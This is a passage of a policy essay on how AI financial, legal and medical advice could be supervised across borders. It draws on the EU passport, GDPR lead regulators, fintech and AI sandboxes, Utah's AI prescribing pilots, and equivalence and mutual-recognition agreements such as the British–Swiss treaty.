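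Clients lose money on CFDs whether the broker is in Limassol or Frankfurt, so loss rates alone are not evidence against the passport. But the passport left one small regulator to supervise a risk that spanned the EU, and made it hard for the countries where clients lost money to intervene. In 2016 France barred Rodeler, the Cypriot company behind the trading site 24option, from doing business there, but Rodeler kept its licence and could go on serving other countries. In June 2020, while the passport still covered Britain, the FCA ordered several Cypriot firms, including Rodeler, to stop selling CFDs to British clients after it found marketing with fake celebrity endorsements. A host state's ban protects only its own residents, so each country had to discover the problem and build its own case.

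In March 2022, ESMA published a peer review of how six home regulators supervised this business. Financial Institutions News' *ESMA publishes peer review on cross border supervision* (2022) reports that Cypriot firms attracted the most complaints and requests for information. ESMA also saw a high risk of harm from the speculative products that many of them sold. It told CySEC to assign more staff to cross-border business and strengthen its enforcement. It also criticised CySEC's slow replies to other regulators. Those delays matter because, under MiFID's emergency procedure, a host regulator must go to the home regulator before it can act.

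Four years later, ESMA (2026) announced that the review had "successfully driven improvements". Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA publishes follow up report to the peer review* (2026) reports that CySEC now tracks requests from abroad automatically, and that far fewer take longer than three months. CySEC also asks applicants more questions about their plans in other countries before it licenses them. ESMA still wants CySEC to look more closely at a firm's past record when deciding on penalties. It also told BaFin to examine risky firms more actively, so the weakness was not limited to small states.

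The follow-up measures what regulators do and contains little about whether clients fare better. ESMA was also, in effect, judging the success of its own review. In September 2026, ESMA's *TRV Risk Monitor* (2026) still listed CFDs among the speculative products that put retail investors at risk. Cypriot firms received 530 of the 769 complaints about CFDs in the 2024 figures, but without knowing how many CFD clients those firms have, it is unclear whether their complaint rate is high or they simply have many clients.

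A dissatisfied Spanish client of a Cypriot broker can sue in a Spanish court if the broker directed its business to Spain, under *Pammer*. The Financial Ombudsman in Nicosia could settle the dispute cheaply, but it works in Greek and English. FIN-NET, a network of European ombudsmen, can help her find it but cannot decide her case.

### A crypto licence from Malta

MiCA gave crypto firms a passport from the end of 2024. Malta, which had licensed such firms under its own law since 2018, approved several large exchanges within weeks. Other regulators suspected that it had moved too quickly, and ESMA reviewed one of the licences, without naming the firm. Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation* reports that the reviewers could not see why Malta had not made the firm fix key deficiencies during the application process. ESMA was broadly satisfied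 with the Maltese regulator's staff and expertise, so the failure seems to have been one of judgement, which more staff would not necessarily fix.

In September 2025, two months after the review, the regulators of France, Italy and Austria jointly called for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto firms directly, having found that national authorities were applying MiCA in markedly different ways. France's regulator added that it might refuse to accept a licence granted elsewhere, although it admitted that this would be legally complicated and a bad signal for the single market. Under MiCA, host states cannot veto such a licence and can only use an emergency procedure much like MiFID's.

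Malta's regulator opposed the change, arguing that centralised supervision would add bureaucracy and slow firms down. Each side had an interest in its argument, since France and Austria were also competing to host crypto firms. Little public evidence shows that clients lost money because of the licence ESMA reviewed. ESMA found in a separate follow-up on investment firms that the feared surge in Maltese cross-border business had not happened. The Binance case is also some evidence against a race to the bottom, since officials in three member states had doubts about the exchange.

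### Moving the largest firms to ESMA

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that ESMA supervise all EU crypto firms, as well as the most important trading venues and the companies that settle trades. Finance ministers narrowed the plan in a position announced on 9 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Savings and investments union*, 2026). Under their version, only the most significant cross-border crypto firms would move to ESMA immediately (The Brussels Times, *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*, 2026). A new full-time board, with a chair and five independent members, would make the decisions.

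Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a newsletter from a Brussels public affairs firm, estimates that ten to fifteen crypto firms would move. He also notes that ESMA's Board of Supervisors, where the national authorities sit, could pause most of the new board's decisions. The objection is fair, because a national regulator that had issued too generous a licence would have a say in whether ESMA could correct it.

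Maldonado (2026), in *El BCE quiere que la ESMA supervise el cripto europeo bajo MiCA*, reports that the European Central Bank asked in November for ESMA to authorise and sanction every crypto firm in the Union. On 7 December the European Parliament's economic committee voted 38 to 8 for a version that covers significant crypto firms and gives ESMA more independence than the ministers would. Parliament must still negotiate with the Council before anything takes effect, according to the Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes* (2026).

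The firms listed in these positions include exchanges, clearing houses and crypto platforms, but not ordinary brokers or advisers. CySEC would still supervise Cypriot CFD brokers, as well as an AI adviser licensed in Cyprus.

### The home-state rule for online services

Most online services in the EU do not need a passport because the E-Commerce Directive gives them a similar freedom to operate across borders without a licence. Member states may not require prior authorisation just because a service is online. States other than the provider's home state also may not restrict the service for reasons within the directive's field, which covers rules on qualifications, authorisation, advertising and liability.

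The CJEU has applied this to licensing rules. In 2019 it considered a French complaint that Airbnb, which served French users from Ireland, was acting as an estate agent without the professional licence France requires. The Court held that France could not enforce the requirement against Airbnb because it had neither asked Ireland to act nor notified the Commission. The Court extended this in 2023, when Google, Meta and TikTok challenged an Austrian law on illegal content. It held that a host state may take measures against a particular service but may not impose general obligations on a whole category of providers based in other member states.

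For investment advice, the home-state rule changes little, since every member state requires a MiFID licence. It could matter far more for legal advice, which has no common licence. Sweden lets anyone give legal advice, while Germany reserves most of it for qualified people. A Stockholm provider of an AI legal assistant could therefore argue that it may serve Germans under Swedish rules. Germany could act against that provider if it seriously endangered consumers, but except in urgent cases Germany would first have to ask Sweden to act. Germany could not apply its licensing law to all such assistants at once, and would otherwise have to rely on Sweden, which has chosen not to supervise legal advice.

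### One lead regulator for data

Under the GDPR, a company with offices in several member states deals mainly with one lead regulator, in the country of its main European establishment. For Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and OpenAI, that is the Irish Data Protection Commission. A foreign company that is subject to the GDPR but has no office in the Union has no lead regulator and may face all of them. DeepSeek was in this position, so the Italian Garante could act alone against it. The Garante sent its file on ChatGPT to Ireland because OpenAI had since set up its European base there. A provider that opens a real headquarters in the Union can therefore deal mainly with one regulator instead of some thirty.

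Under the GDPR, unlike the MiFID passport, the lead regulator must show its draft decision to the other regulators concerned. If they object and it does not give way, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, decides by vote. Objections have led to much larger fines. In 2020 the Irish regulator proposed fining WhatsApp 30 to 50 million euros, and the final fine in 2021 was 225 million. In 2022 it proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States, but the Board required one, and in 2023 the regulator fined Meta 1.2 billion euros.

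Critics say these cases prove that Ireland protects the companies it hosts. The Irish regulator replies that it has a huge caseload, must give companies a fair hearing, and has issued most of the largest GDPR fines. It also delayed Google's Bard and Meta's assistant for users across the EU, which a regulator eager to please these companies would not have done lightly. The cases show that a home regulator can interpret the same law and facts very differently from its peers, and that a vote among them can correct this, though it makes cases slower. From April 2027, a new EU regulation will give regulators 15 months for most cross-border investigations, with extensions for complex ones.

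The GDPR works best for the client. The Madrid saver can complain in Spanish to Spain's data protection authority, which passes her complaint on. If the regulators reject it, the Spanish authority issues the decision, so she can challenge it in a Spanish court.

| Case | Common rules | Capable home regulator | Reason to protect foreigners | Redress in the client's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
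| CFDs from Cyprus | No limits on leverage until 2018 | Failed; since improved | Weak | Partly failed |
| Crypto licence from Malta | Held | Failed in one licence | Doubtful | Not tested |
| E-Commerce Directive | Few outside finance | May not exist | Weak | Courts only, in many fields |
| Data protection in Ireland | Held | Slow | Doubtful, but others can outvote it | Held |

These judgments are rough, and the column on reasons to protect foreigners is the most speculative, since nobody can observe a regulator's motives. But in financial and data law, different supervisors oversaw firms under the same rules, so the written rules were seldom the main problem.

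### What a passport for AI advice would need

A firm can already use the European passport to offer AI advice across borders. If a company in Limassol gets a MiFID licence for an app that recommends funds, it can notify CySEC, the Cypriot regulator, and start advising a saver in Madrid about a month later. The duty to recommend only suitable investments applies in full, because under EU law the firm is as responsible for automated advice as it is for advice from an employee.

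But the passport was built for firms that grew slowly. A human advisory firm that wanted Spanish clients had to hire Spanish speakers, which gave CySEC some warning and limited the number of people the firm could harm. The German, Czech and Luxembourg regulators now check applicants' language skills before they license cross-border business, according to Regulation Tomorrow. An AI adviser would pass that check on its first day in every EU language. The check would be more useful if it also covered the people who handle complaints and the advice itself, such as whether the app knows how Spain taxes a Luxembourg fund. If one company in Lithuania could gain 2.5 million foreign clients in two years with an ordinary investment service, a home regulator could become responsible for advice to several million foreigners before its next annual budget.

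Under a revised passport, firms could pay their home regulator a fee for each client abroad, so that its resources grow with the number of those clients. Above a certain number of clients abroad, supervision could move to ESMA, as currently proposed for crypto firms, or the host states could get a vote, as they have under the GDPR. The vote would do more to correct a lenient home regulator, but ESMA would probably act faster.

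AI also makes it easier for the host state to help. The CNMV cannot easily listen in on a telephone call from Limassol, but in an afternoon its staff could ask an app five hundred test questions, posing as clients with different ages, incomes and debts, and see how often it recommends something unsuitable. The app may answer real clients differently, though, if it remembers them. Transcripts of real clients' conversations would be the best evidence, but a host regulator normally has to ask the home regulator to obtain them. A passport for AI advice could let the host regulator demand its own residents' transcripts directly from the firm, with safeguards for privacy. CySEC's slow replies before 2022 are the best argument for this change.

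A general-purpose assistant has no passport because its provider holds no licence. Even a licensed provider could not use a passport for everything a user might ask. The MiFID passport would cover advice on a Luxembourg fund, and insurance and mortgage advisers have separate passports. No EU passport covers an assistant's answers about a heart drug or a clause in a parent's will, so for those the provider would have to rely on the E-Commerce Directive and its home state's rules.

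If regulators decided that the California company needed a MiFID licence, it would probably apply through Ireland, as other American technology companies have. The Irish central bank would then supervise the investment advice that most large assistants give in Europe. The eight passported firms it supervises now have fewer than a million clients abroad. Ireland's data protection regulator is already in this position, and the central bank would have the same reasons to go slowly. Having ESMA supervise such firms directly would avoid that, but the ministers declined to move all crypto firms there at once, which suggests that they would be slow to add investment advisers.

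For now, ESMA is addressing AI through licensed firms. Hodge (2026), in *EU's financial regulator prioritizes AI, tokenization as key risks for 2027*, reports that it has made AI a priority for national regulators in 2027. This gives CySEC a reason to examine the robo-adviser in Limassol, but the CNMV still has no licence file to examine for the assistant that the Madrid saver actually used.

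## Regulatory sandboxes and tests across borders

A passport requires a full licence, which is a heavy requirement for a firm that does not yet know whether its service works. Many countries let such a firm first try the service on a limited number of real customers under the regulator's supervision, in schemes called sandboxes. Britain's FCA opened the first one in 2016, and by 2021 there were 73 in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022).

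A provider of AI advice might hope to find a sandbox abroad whose test is easier to meet than the rules at home, and to use the results to enter other countries.

### How the British sandbox works

Suppose the Berlin firm wanted to try its savings app on people in Manchester. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five conditions for entering the sandbox. The firm must plan to carry out or support financial services business in the United Kingdom. Its idea must be genuinely innovative and bring consumers an identifiable benefit. The firm must also need the sandbox and be ready to test its idea.

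A start-up without a British licence usually receives a restricted authorisation, which covers only the activities in the test and caps their volume. The FCA can also waive some of its own rules, give the firm individual guidance, or promise in writing not to take enforcement action over the test.

A case officer helps each firm design its test and safeguards, which depend on the risk. In some early trials of automated investment advice, a qualified adviser reviewed the software's recommendations. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Every firm needs an exit plan so that it can stop at any point with little harm to customers. One firm used its plan because too few people signed up. At the end of the test, each firm writes a report on the results and can apply for a full licence.

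Firms from Canada, Singapore and the United States applied in the first year, but the tests covered only business in the UK. The Berlin firm would finish with evidence about savers in Manchester, and perhaps a British licence, but neither would let it advise anyone in Sydney.

### Funding and survival

One aim of the FCA's sandbox was to help young firms raise money. Firms entered in five rounds between 2016 and 2019, so Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, could compare start-ups already in the sandbox with others that would enter later, 56 firms in all. Entry raised a firm's chance of obtaining capital in a given quarter by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1 per cent. The amount raised grew by about 15 per cent, or 700,000 dollars, over the next two years. The extra money came especially from foreign and first-time investors. They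 probably knew least about the firms, so the FCA's scrutiny may have reassured them.

The 15 per cent figure is less reliable. Firms raised nothing in about 94 per cent of quarters, and the calculation uses the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. With so many zeros, the percentage depends partly on whether amounts are measured in dollars or millions of dollars, although Cornelli and colleagues report that other methods support their finding.

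Cornelli and colleagues also found that 75 per cent of sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60 per cent of similar firms that never entered. They caution that entry was not random, and this comparison cannot separate the effect of the sandbox from the FCA's skill in choosing firms.

Hellmann and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the sandbox from the FCA's selection of strong firms by pairing each sandbox firm with a start-up founded in the same industry and year. They had 46 pairs for company size and 38 for fundraising. The sandbox firms had more employees and raised money more often than their counterparts, but they did no better after entering than before. This suggests that the FCA mostly picked firms that were already strong, though the samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit from the sandbox.

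They also found that after one company entered the sandbox, more start-ups outside it appeared in the same industry within two or three quarters, and more of them raised money after a year. Rivals may have learned from the tests what the FCA would accept. Neither study measured whether customers were better off.

### Seventeen regulators and no tests

In early 2018 the FCA proposed a "global sandbox". A new group of financial regulators, the Global Financial Innovation Network, launched a pilot in January 2019 for firms that wanted to test in several countries. Seventeen regulators took part, and 44 firms applied during the one-month window. In April the regulators chose eight and spent the next six months helping them write testing plans, but none of them tested anything.

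The Global Financial Innovation Network's *Cross-Border Testing* (2020) reports that each firm had to meet the separate criteria of every regulator involved, and that none produced a testing plan that did. Some firms were still developing their product. Others could not find partners abroad. This mattered most for companies selling compliance software, because they needed a regulated firm to work with before a national sandbox would admit them.

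The regulators had also assumed everyone knew what "cross-border testing" meant, but some applicants wanted to offer a service that itself crossed borders, such as sending money abroad, while others only wanted an introduction to a foreign regulator. Firms had to apply to each regulator separately, typically filing four to six applications and in some cases 14. Some chose regulators with no authority over their business. Hardly any large international firms applied, perhaps because the window was short or because they could not see the benefit.

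For a second round, the network introduced a single application form, a guide to what each regulator covered and a lead regulator for each firm. Two firms reached live testing in 2021 (Global Financial Innovation Network, 2022). Bedrock AI tested a tool that searches company documents for signs of trouble, but only with the regulators of four Canadian provinces. BR-AG, a Polish company, developed a template for sustainability reporting with regulators from Lithuania, Bahrain, Bermuda and elsewhere. Both products were meant mainly to help regulators supervise companies, and neither gave advice to the public.

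| | FCA sandbox, first two rounds | Network's pilot | Network's second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | 1 | 17 | 23 |
| Applications | 146 | 44 | 38 |
| Chosen to plan a test | 50 | 8 | 9 |
| Tested | 41 | 0 | 2 |

The FCA and the network differed most after selection. Four in five firms that the FCA chose went on to test, compared with two of the 17 that the network chose across both rounds. The main obstacle was that some regulators admitted unlicensed firms to their sandboxes and others did not, and simpler paperwork could not remove it. The network had said from the start that it would not harmonise the rules.

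An AI adviser would probably have found this harder than the applicants did. Most firms in the second round sold compliance technology, which many of the countries did not license. The Berlin firm would have faced a licensing rule in almost every country. A test that requires a licence first is of little use to a firm trying to find out whether a licence is worth having. The network has since grown to more than 70 organisations, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN)*, but it does not appear to have run a third round.

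### Fintech bridges

Governments have also tried agreements between pairs of countries. Britain signed its first "fintech bridges" with Singapore and South Korea in 2016, and later added Hong Kong, China and Australia. Typically, each regulator agrees to refer promising firms to the other, help firms referred to it understand local rules, and share information about new technology.

Some firms asked the network for introductions in 2019. A bridge between Berlin and Singapore would give the savings firm an official to call, but the firm would still need a Singapore licence before advising clients there. The governments do not appear to have published counts of the referrals made or the licences that followed, so there is little evidence that the bridges have achieved much beyond contacts between officials.

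### Sandboxes under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have an AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. Spain started early, choosing twelve high-risk systems for a trial sandbox in 2025.

A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined under the Act for breaches during the test, though it must still compensate anyone it harms. Afterwards the authority gives the company written proof of what it did and an exit report. The Act requires participation in one state's sandbox to have the same legal effect throughout the Union. Authorities and assessment bodies elsewhere must take the report positively into account to speed up their own checks.

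This is more than the network ever offered, but it is not a licence. If the Berlin firm tested a credit-scoring system in Spain, the Spanish report could shorten its formal assessment in Germany, but German officials could still find faults that the Spanish ones had missed. The report concerns the AI Act, so the firm would still need a MiFID licence to recommend funds, even if a financial supervisor had helped to oversee the test.

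### AI Live Testing in Britain

The FCA's AI Live Testing, which began in 2025, is for firms ready to use an AI system with British customers. The FCA discusses with each firm how to judge the system's answers and monitor it after launch, and the ordinary rules still apply. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first group. The second group's trials include the AI-enabled targeted support for investments described earlier.

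The scheme therefore produces evidence about licensed firms' assistants. It does not cover the Manchester saver's general-purpose assistant, so the review that Mills recommended would need another source of evidence on such tools. A successful British trial also does not bind regulators abroad.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further than any of these schemes by letting AI make decisions that the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. A company applies to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend particular rules for twelve months. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office must do this with the agency that regulates the field.

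The first prescribing pilot, with Doctronic, went live in January 2026. Its AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, but it may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled drugs. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing division promises not to take action over unlicensed practice if Doctronic follows the plan. Patients can still sue. Doctronic needs written permission to mention the agreement in its advertising, which limits its use as an endorsement.

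Doctors check the AI's work in three stages. The Utah Department of Commerce describes similar stages in a second pilot, run by Legion for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. In October the state began a third pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI can issue new acne prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the stages in that pilot.

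| Pilot | What the AI may do | Doctor approves beforehand | Doctor checks afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew common medicines | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |
| Legion | Renew psychiatric medicines | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla | Issue new acne treatments from a short list | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |

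Legion's AI must agree with the doctor in more than 98 per cent of cases in the first stage and more than 99 per cent in the second. Doctronic's plan lists agreement with doctors as a measure but sets no pass mark.

Even a perfect record over 1,250 cases would not rule out rare errors. By a standard rule of thumb, if *n* independent cases contain no serious error, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is 1.2 per cent for the first 250 cases and 0.24 per cent, or roughly one patient in 400, for all 1,250. Both limits hold only if the reviewing doctors would have caught every error.

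### Is the patient in Utah?

The waiver binds only Utah's authorities, so it matters where the patient is. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) reports that Doctronic's patients confirm they are in Utah, choose a pharmacy in the state, and upload an identity document and a selfie. The agreement requires a formal identity check but no check on the location of the patient's phone or computer. It covers the prescriptions of "a Utah resident", who may be outside the state when requesting a renewal.

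A Utah resident on a skiing holiday in Colorado could therefore pass every check by ticking the wrong box. Under the usual American rule, her care would take place in Colorado, which has not waived any of its rules, and the prosecution of Christian Hageseth showed that a state can prosecute a prescriber in another state. The requirement to use a Utah pharmacy is the best practical safeguard, because a patient in Colorado would have to go home or find someone to collect the medicine. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a newsletter from the law firm Quarles, warns that the pilot raises important questions for pharmacies and providers that work across state lines.

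### Do states compete by relaxing their rules?

Critics can argue that sandboxes enable regulatory arbitrage, because states attract companies by suspending rules and companies go where the rules are weakest. Other states are following Utah. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* lists Arizona, Texas and Wyoming as building similar schemes. The law firm Hooper Lundy (2026) describes a proposed federal law, the SANDBOX Act, that would allow waivers of up to ten years.

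Providers can't easily use a waiver for regulatory arbitrage if it stops at the state border. Doctronic works with doctors in all 50 states, but its AI can renew prescriptions only in Utah, and moving its headquarters there would not let the AI renew them in Nevada. Utah has changed the rule for its own residents, who will be harmed if the AI makes mistakes, so the state has a reason for caution that Cyprus lacked when its brokers sold CFDs to Spaniards.

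Companies have a stronger incentive to look for the easiest sandbox when other countries recognise its results. One member state's sandbox counts throughout the EU, so a company can use its exit report in other member states. Common rules for sandboxes and other states' freedom to disagree with the report limit this incentive, but nobody will know by how much until the sandboxes are running.

States could still relax the terms of their tests to win business, even if no company escapes another state's law. Utah's record on this is mixed. The Legion agreement added pass marks and narrowed the list of medicines. The Nolla agreement covers new prescriptions and requires fewer reviews, although acne creams carry less risk than heart drugs. Its clause on lawsuits refers only to people who are physically harmed and makes an exception for the relief the agreement grants (Utah Office of Artificial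 Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026), while Doctronic's agreement preserves the legal remedies of anyone harmed. Nolla's pilot also began before Doctronic's first twelve months ended.

Doctors have objected to the speed. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that the board had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. The state defended its pilots as controlled tests in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

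### Evidence that other regulators can use

Utah says it wants to "demonstrate real-world results that inform best practices". About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. An outside team had found potential weaknesses when it tried to misuse the system. A doctor still had to authorise every prescription, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

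That is a fair account of an early trial, but another state would need more before relying on it. Doctronic supplied the analysis of cases where its AI and the doctors disagreed. The plan includes no comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way, so it cannot show whether the AI is safer than a busy clinic. Agreement with a doctor is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, especially if the doctor sees the AI's decision first.

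Some of what a sandbox produces is more useful in other jurisdictions than its success rates. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published in May, examines whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's health records before renewing a prescription. It compares the advantages of seeing the records with what American clinicians usually know when they renew a prescription. Officials in Texas could use that reasoning without trusting any of Doctronic's figures. Spain's AI supervisor has similarly published compliance guides that draw on its sandbox.

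Whether a test's results apply in another jurisdiction also depends on the subject of the advice. Two drugs that interact badly in Utah also do so in Nevada, but a fund that suits a saver in Manchester may be a poor choice in Madrid because of Spanish tax. Regulators also need to agree on what they are measuring before a test starts. In the Bedrock AI test, the Canadian regulators had to work out their success criteria after the test had begun.

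AI makes one kind of joint test much easier. The CNMV could test an app from Limassol with simulated clients, and several regulators could run such a test together, each in its own language, and compare the answers. They would not need a local partner, a licence or real customers, the lack of which stopped many of the network's applicants. In November 2025 the FCA and Singapore's financial regulator announced a partnership on AI in finance that is to include joint testing, but no results appear to be public yet.

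Simulated clients are an imperfect substitute for real ones. Oxford researchers found in 2025 that AI models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of medical test cases, but members of the public who consulted the same models named one in only about a third. People left out important details or misunderstood the replies. Regulators would therefore need some trials with real users. They would also have to repeat at least the simulated tests whenever the provider changed the model.

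## Mutual recognition and equivalence

One country's approval of an AI adviser counts in another only if the second country agrees to rely on it. Even regulators that test an adviser together can each still require their own licence. States can prepare for such reliance by harmonising their rules (writing the same ones). One state can also declare another's rules good enough (equivalence), or two states can agree to accept each other's licences, tests or supervision (mutual recognition).

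| Arrangement | Who decides | What the host state accepts | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised rules | The states together | Nothing automatically, since each may still require its own licence | The states together, or one by leaving |
| Equivalence | The host state alone | The home state's rules and supervision, for one stated purpose | The host state alone |
| Mutual recognition | Both states | Whatever the agreement lists, such as licences or test results | Either state, by an agreed procedure |

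The European passport combines harmonised rules with recognition of licences. Britain kept nearly all the EU's financial rules when it left, but its firms still lost the passport, so having similar rules is not enough to give access.

### Equivalence and how it ends

The European Commission makes equivalence decisions for the EU. Since January 2018, EU investment firms have had to trade most shares on exchanges in the Union or in a country that the Commission considers equivalent for this purpose. The Commission approved American, Hong Kong and Australian exchanges without an end date, but approved Swiss exchanges for only one year. It tied any extension to progress on a wider treaty between Switzerland and the EU, which had little to do with how well the Swiss supervised their exchanges. It extended the approval by six months, then let it lapse on 30 June 2019.

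Switzerland responded by forbidding EU exchanges to trade Swiss shares. Once nobody traded those shares inside the EU, the EU rule no longer applied to them, and European firms could keep buying them in Zurich. Switzerland lifted the ban in 2025, after the EU had narrowed its rule. This defence worked because Swiss shares have a natural home market. A country whose firms sell advice has no similar defence, because the Madrid saver can ask almost anyone about a Luxembourg fund.

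The European Commission has not granted British investment firms an equivalence decision. When the Brexit transition period ended, it said it needed to know how far Britain intended to depart from EU rules. It did approve London's clearing houses, which guarantee trades between banks, and has extended that approval to June 2028. EU banks' dependence on those clearing houses seems to have mattered at least as much as the quality of British rules. A decision for investment firms would in any case have covered only professional clients.

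Britain has been more open to foreign funds. In 2024 it declared the EU's rules for most retail funds equivalent, so the manager of such a fund in Luxembourg can offer it to the public in Manchester once the FCA has recognised it. A Luxembourg firm that wants to recommend the same fund there still needs a British licence or an exclusion. The difference makes some sense, because a supervisor can review a fund's prospectus in advance but not a firm's future advice.

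### Britain and Switzerland

The Berne Financial Services Agreement between Britain and Switzerland entered into force on 1 January 2026. A sheet of key points, *Berne Financial Services Agreement*, describes it as the first binding treaty in which two international financial centres recognise each other's legal and supervisory frameworks as equivalent.

Under the terms set out in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Mutual Recognition in Financial Services* (2026), a Zurich advisory firm that wants British clients notifies the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). FINMA, the Swiss regulator, has 60 days to confirm that the firm is eligible and in good standing, and the FCA then has 30 days to put it on a public register. Britain sets aside its own licensing requirement for that firm, along with most of its rules on conduct, training, complaints and compensation, and FINMA remains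 the supervisor.

The treaty leaves out most people, since it covers only companies, institutions and individuals with net assets above 2 million pounds, not counting their main home or pension. The firm must check that an individual client can make her own investment decisions and understands the risks. It must also warn her in writing about the protections she will lose, and get a separate signed statement that she understands this. The FCA's guidelines for firms, *The Berne Financial Services Agreement (BFSA)* (2025), add that the firm must tell clients that the British ombudsman and compensation scheme are unavailable. The Manchester saver, with the equivalent of 40,000 euros, would need more than fifty times as much money to qualify. Britain could give up so many of its own rules because the agreement excludes the people who most need them.

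In the other direction, Swiss law already lets British firms advise professional and wealthy clients in Switzerland from Britain. The treaty mainly exempts the firms' visiting advisers from registering in Switzerland. The firms must still join a Swiss ombudsman where Swiss law requires it.

The treaty also does more than EU equivalence to restrain either side from acting alone. If the FCA suspects that a Swiss firm is harming British clients, it must normally raise the matter with FINMA. If their talks fail, it can demand information from the firm directly and bar it from some or all British business. In an emergency it can act at once. A state that wants to stop recognising a whole sector must give reasons, consult the other side and normally wait 90 days before issuing a final notice, which takes effect at least 90 days later. The two governments must then discuss how firms will wind down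 existing business. Each must also tell the other about relevant rule changes before consulting the public on them, but neither can block the other's changes. Clients cannot enforce any of this in court, because the treaty gives no rights to private persons. These procedures are less than a year old and largely untried.

### When a court ends recognition

The GDPR has its own form of equivalence. If the Commission decides that a country protects personal data adequately, companies may send data there without further safeguards. The CJEU has read "adequate" to mean essentially equivalent to EU protection, and has twice struck down adequacy decisions for the United States.

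Both cases began when Max Schrems, an Austrian, complained about Facebook's transfers of his data. In 2015 the Court annulled the 2000 Safe Harbour arrangement. In 2020 it annulled the successor, Privacy Shield, without a transition period, although more than 5,000 companies relied on it. The main problem was American surveillance law, which gave intelligence agencies wide access to the data and Europeans no effective remedy. Many companies, including Meta, continued their transfers under standard contract terms. Meta's continued transfers led to its fine in Ireland.

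Under the current arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, an American company publicly commits to a set of privacy principles, and the US Federal Trade Commission can act against it if it breaks them. A new American review court hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, and a Spaniard, for example, can start such a complaint with Spain's data protection authority. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, but it judged the facts as they stood in 2023, before the US government removed several members of the board that checks whether intelligence agencies respect privacy. Those removals, in January 2025, left the board unable to take formal decisions. The French politician who brought the case appealed.

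An agreement on AI advice could have the same problem. Spain might recognise American supervision in good faith, and the American supervisor might lose its staff or independence a year later.

### Product tests and medical licences

Agreements on product testing require less trust. Typically, a laboratory in the exporting country tests a product against the importing country's rules, so neither country has to accept the other's standards. The EU and the United States signed such an agreement in 1998. It worked for telecommunications equipment, but the parts on electrical safety and medical devices hardly functioned, because regulators were unwilling to rely on the foreign testing bodies. The part on medicine factories began to work only after the two sides had examined each other's inspectors. The US Food and Drug Administration finished assessing each member state's inspectorate in 2019.

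Unrelated disputes can disrupt even these modest agreements. In May 2021 the EU declined to update the medical devices chapter of its testing agreement with Switzerland while the two still disagreed over the wider treaty. Swiss manufacturers then needed a representative in the EU, as other foreign manufacturers do.

American states use compacts, which are agreements that each member enacts as its own law. Under the doctors' compact, which has more than 40 members, a doctor's main state checks her record once, and the other states she chooses then quickly issue their own licences. The nurses' compact goes further, because a nurse with a multistate licence from her home state may treat patients in every other member state. This became easier for states to accept once they had agreed on common requirements such as criminal record checks.

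Under both compacts, the home state vouches for the professional, while the patient's state, where any harm would occur, applies its own rules on practice and can discipline the professional. This division would suit AI advice better than the British–Swiss one, which leaves nearly everything to the home regulator.

### Recognising the provider's licence

The simplest agreement on AI advice would copy the British–Swiss treaty, with Spain accepting a provider's home licence. This would not help the California company, which has no licence to give investment advice. If the FCA is right that general-purpose assistants do not give regulated advice, a British provider of such an assistant would have no such licence either. Differences over what counts as advice are therefore a bigger obstacle than differences over how advisers must behave.

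Even when a provider is licensed abroad, the host state has to decide whether the foreign regulator is good enough to rely on. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, while each state's own regulator would license its companies. The organisation would check whether a state had adopted agreed minimum rules and could enforce them. Certified states would refuse AI products from uncertified ones, and might have to do so to keep their certificates. That requirement would address a common weakness of treaties, which is that each state prefers to leave enforcement against violators to others.

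Aviation is the closest precedent. The UN's aviation organisation sets standards for licensing but issues no licences itself. Chinese law accepts foreign pilots' licences and aircraft certificates if the requirements for issuing them meet those standards, and the EU has a similar rule.

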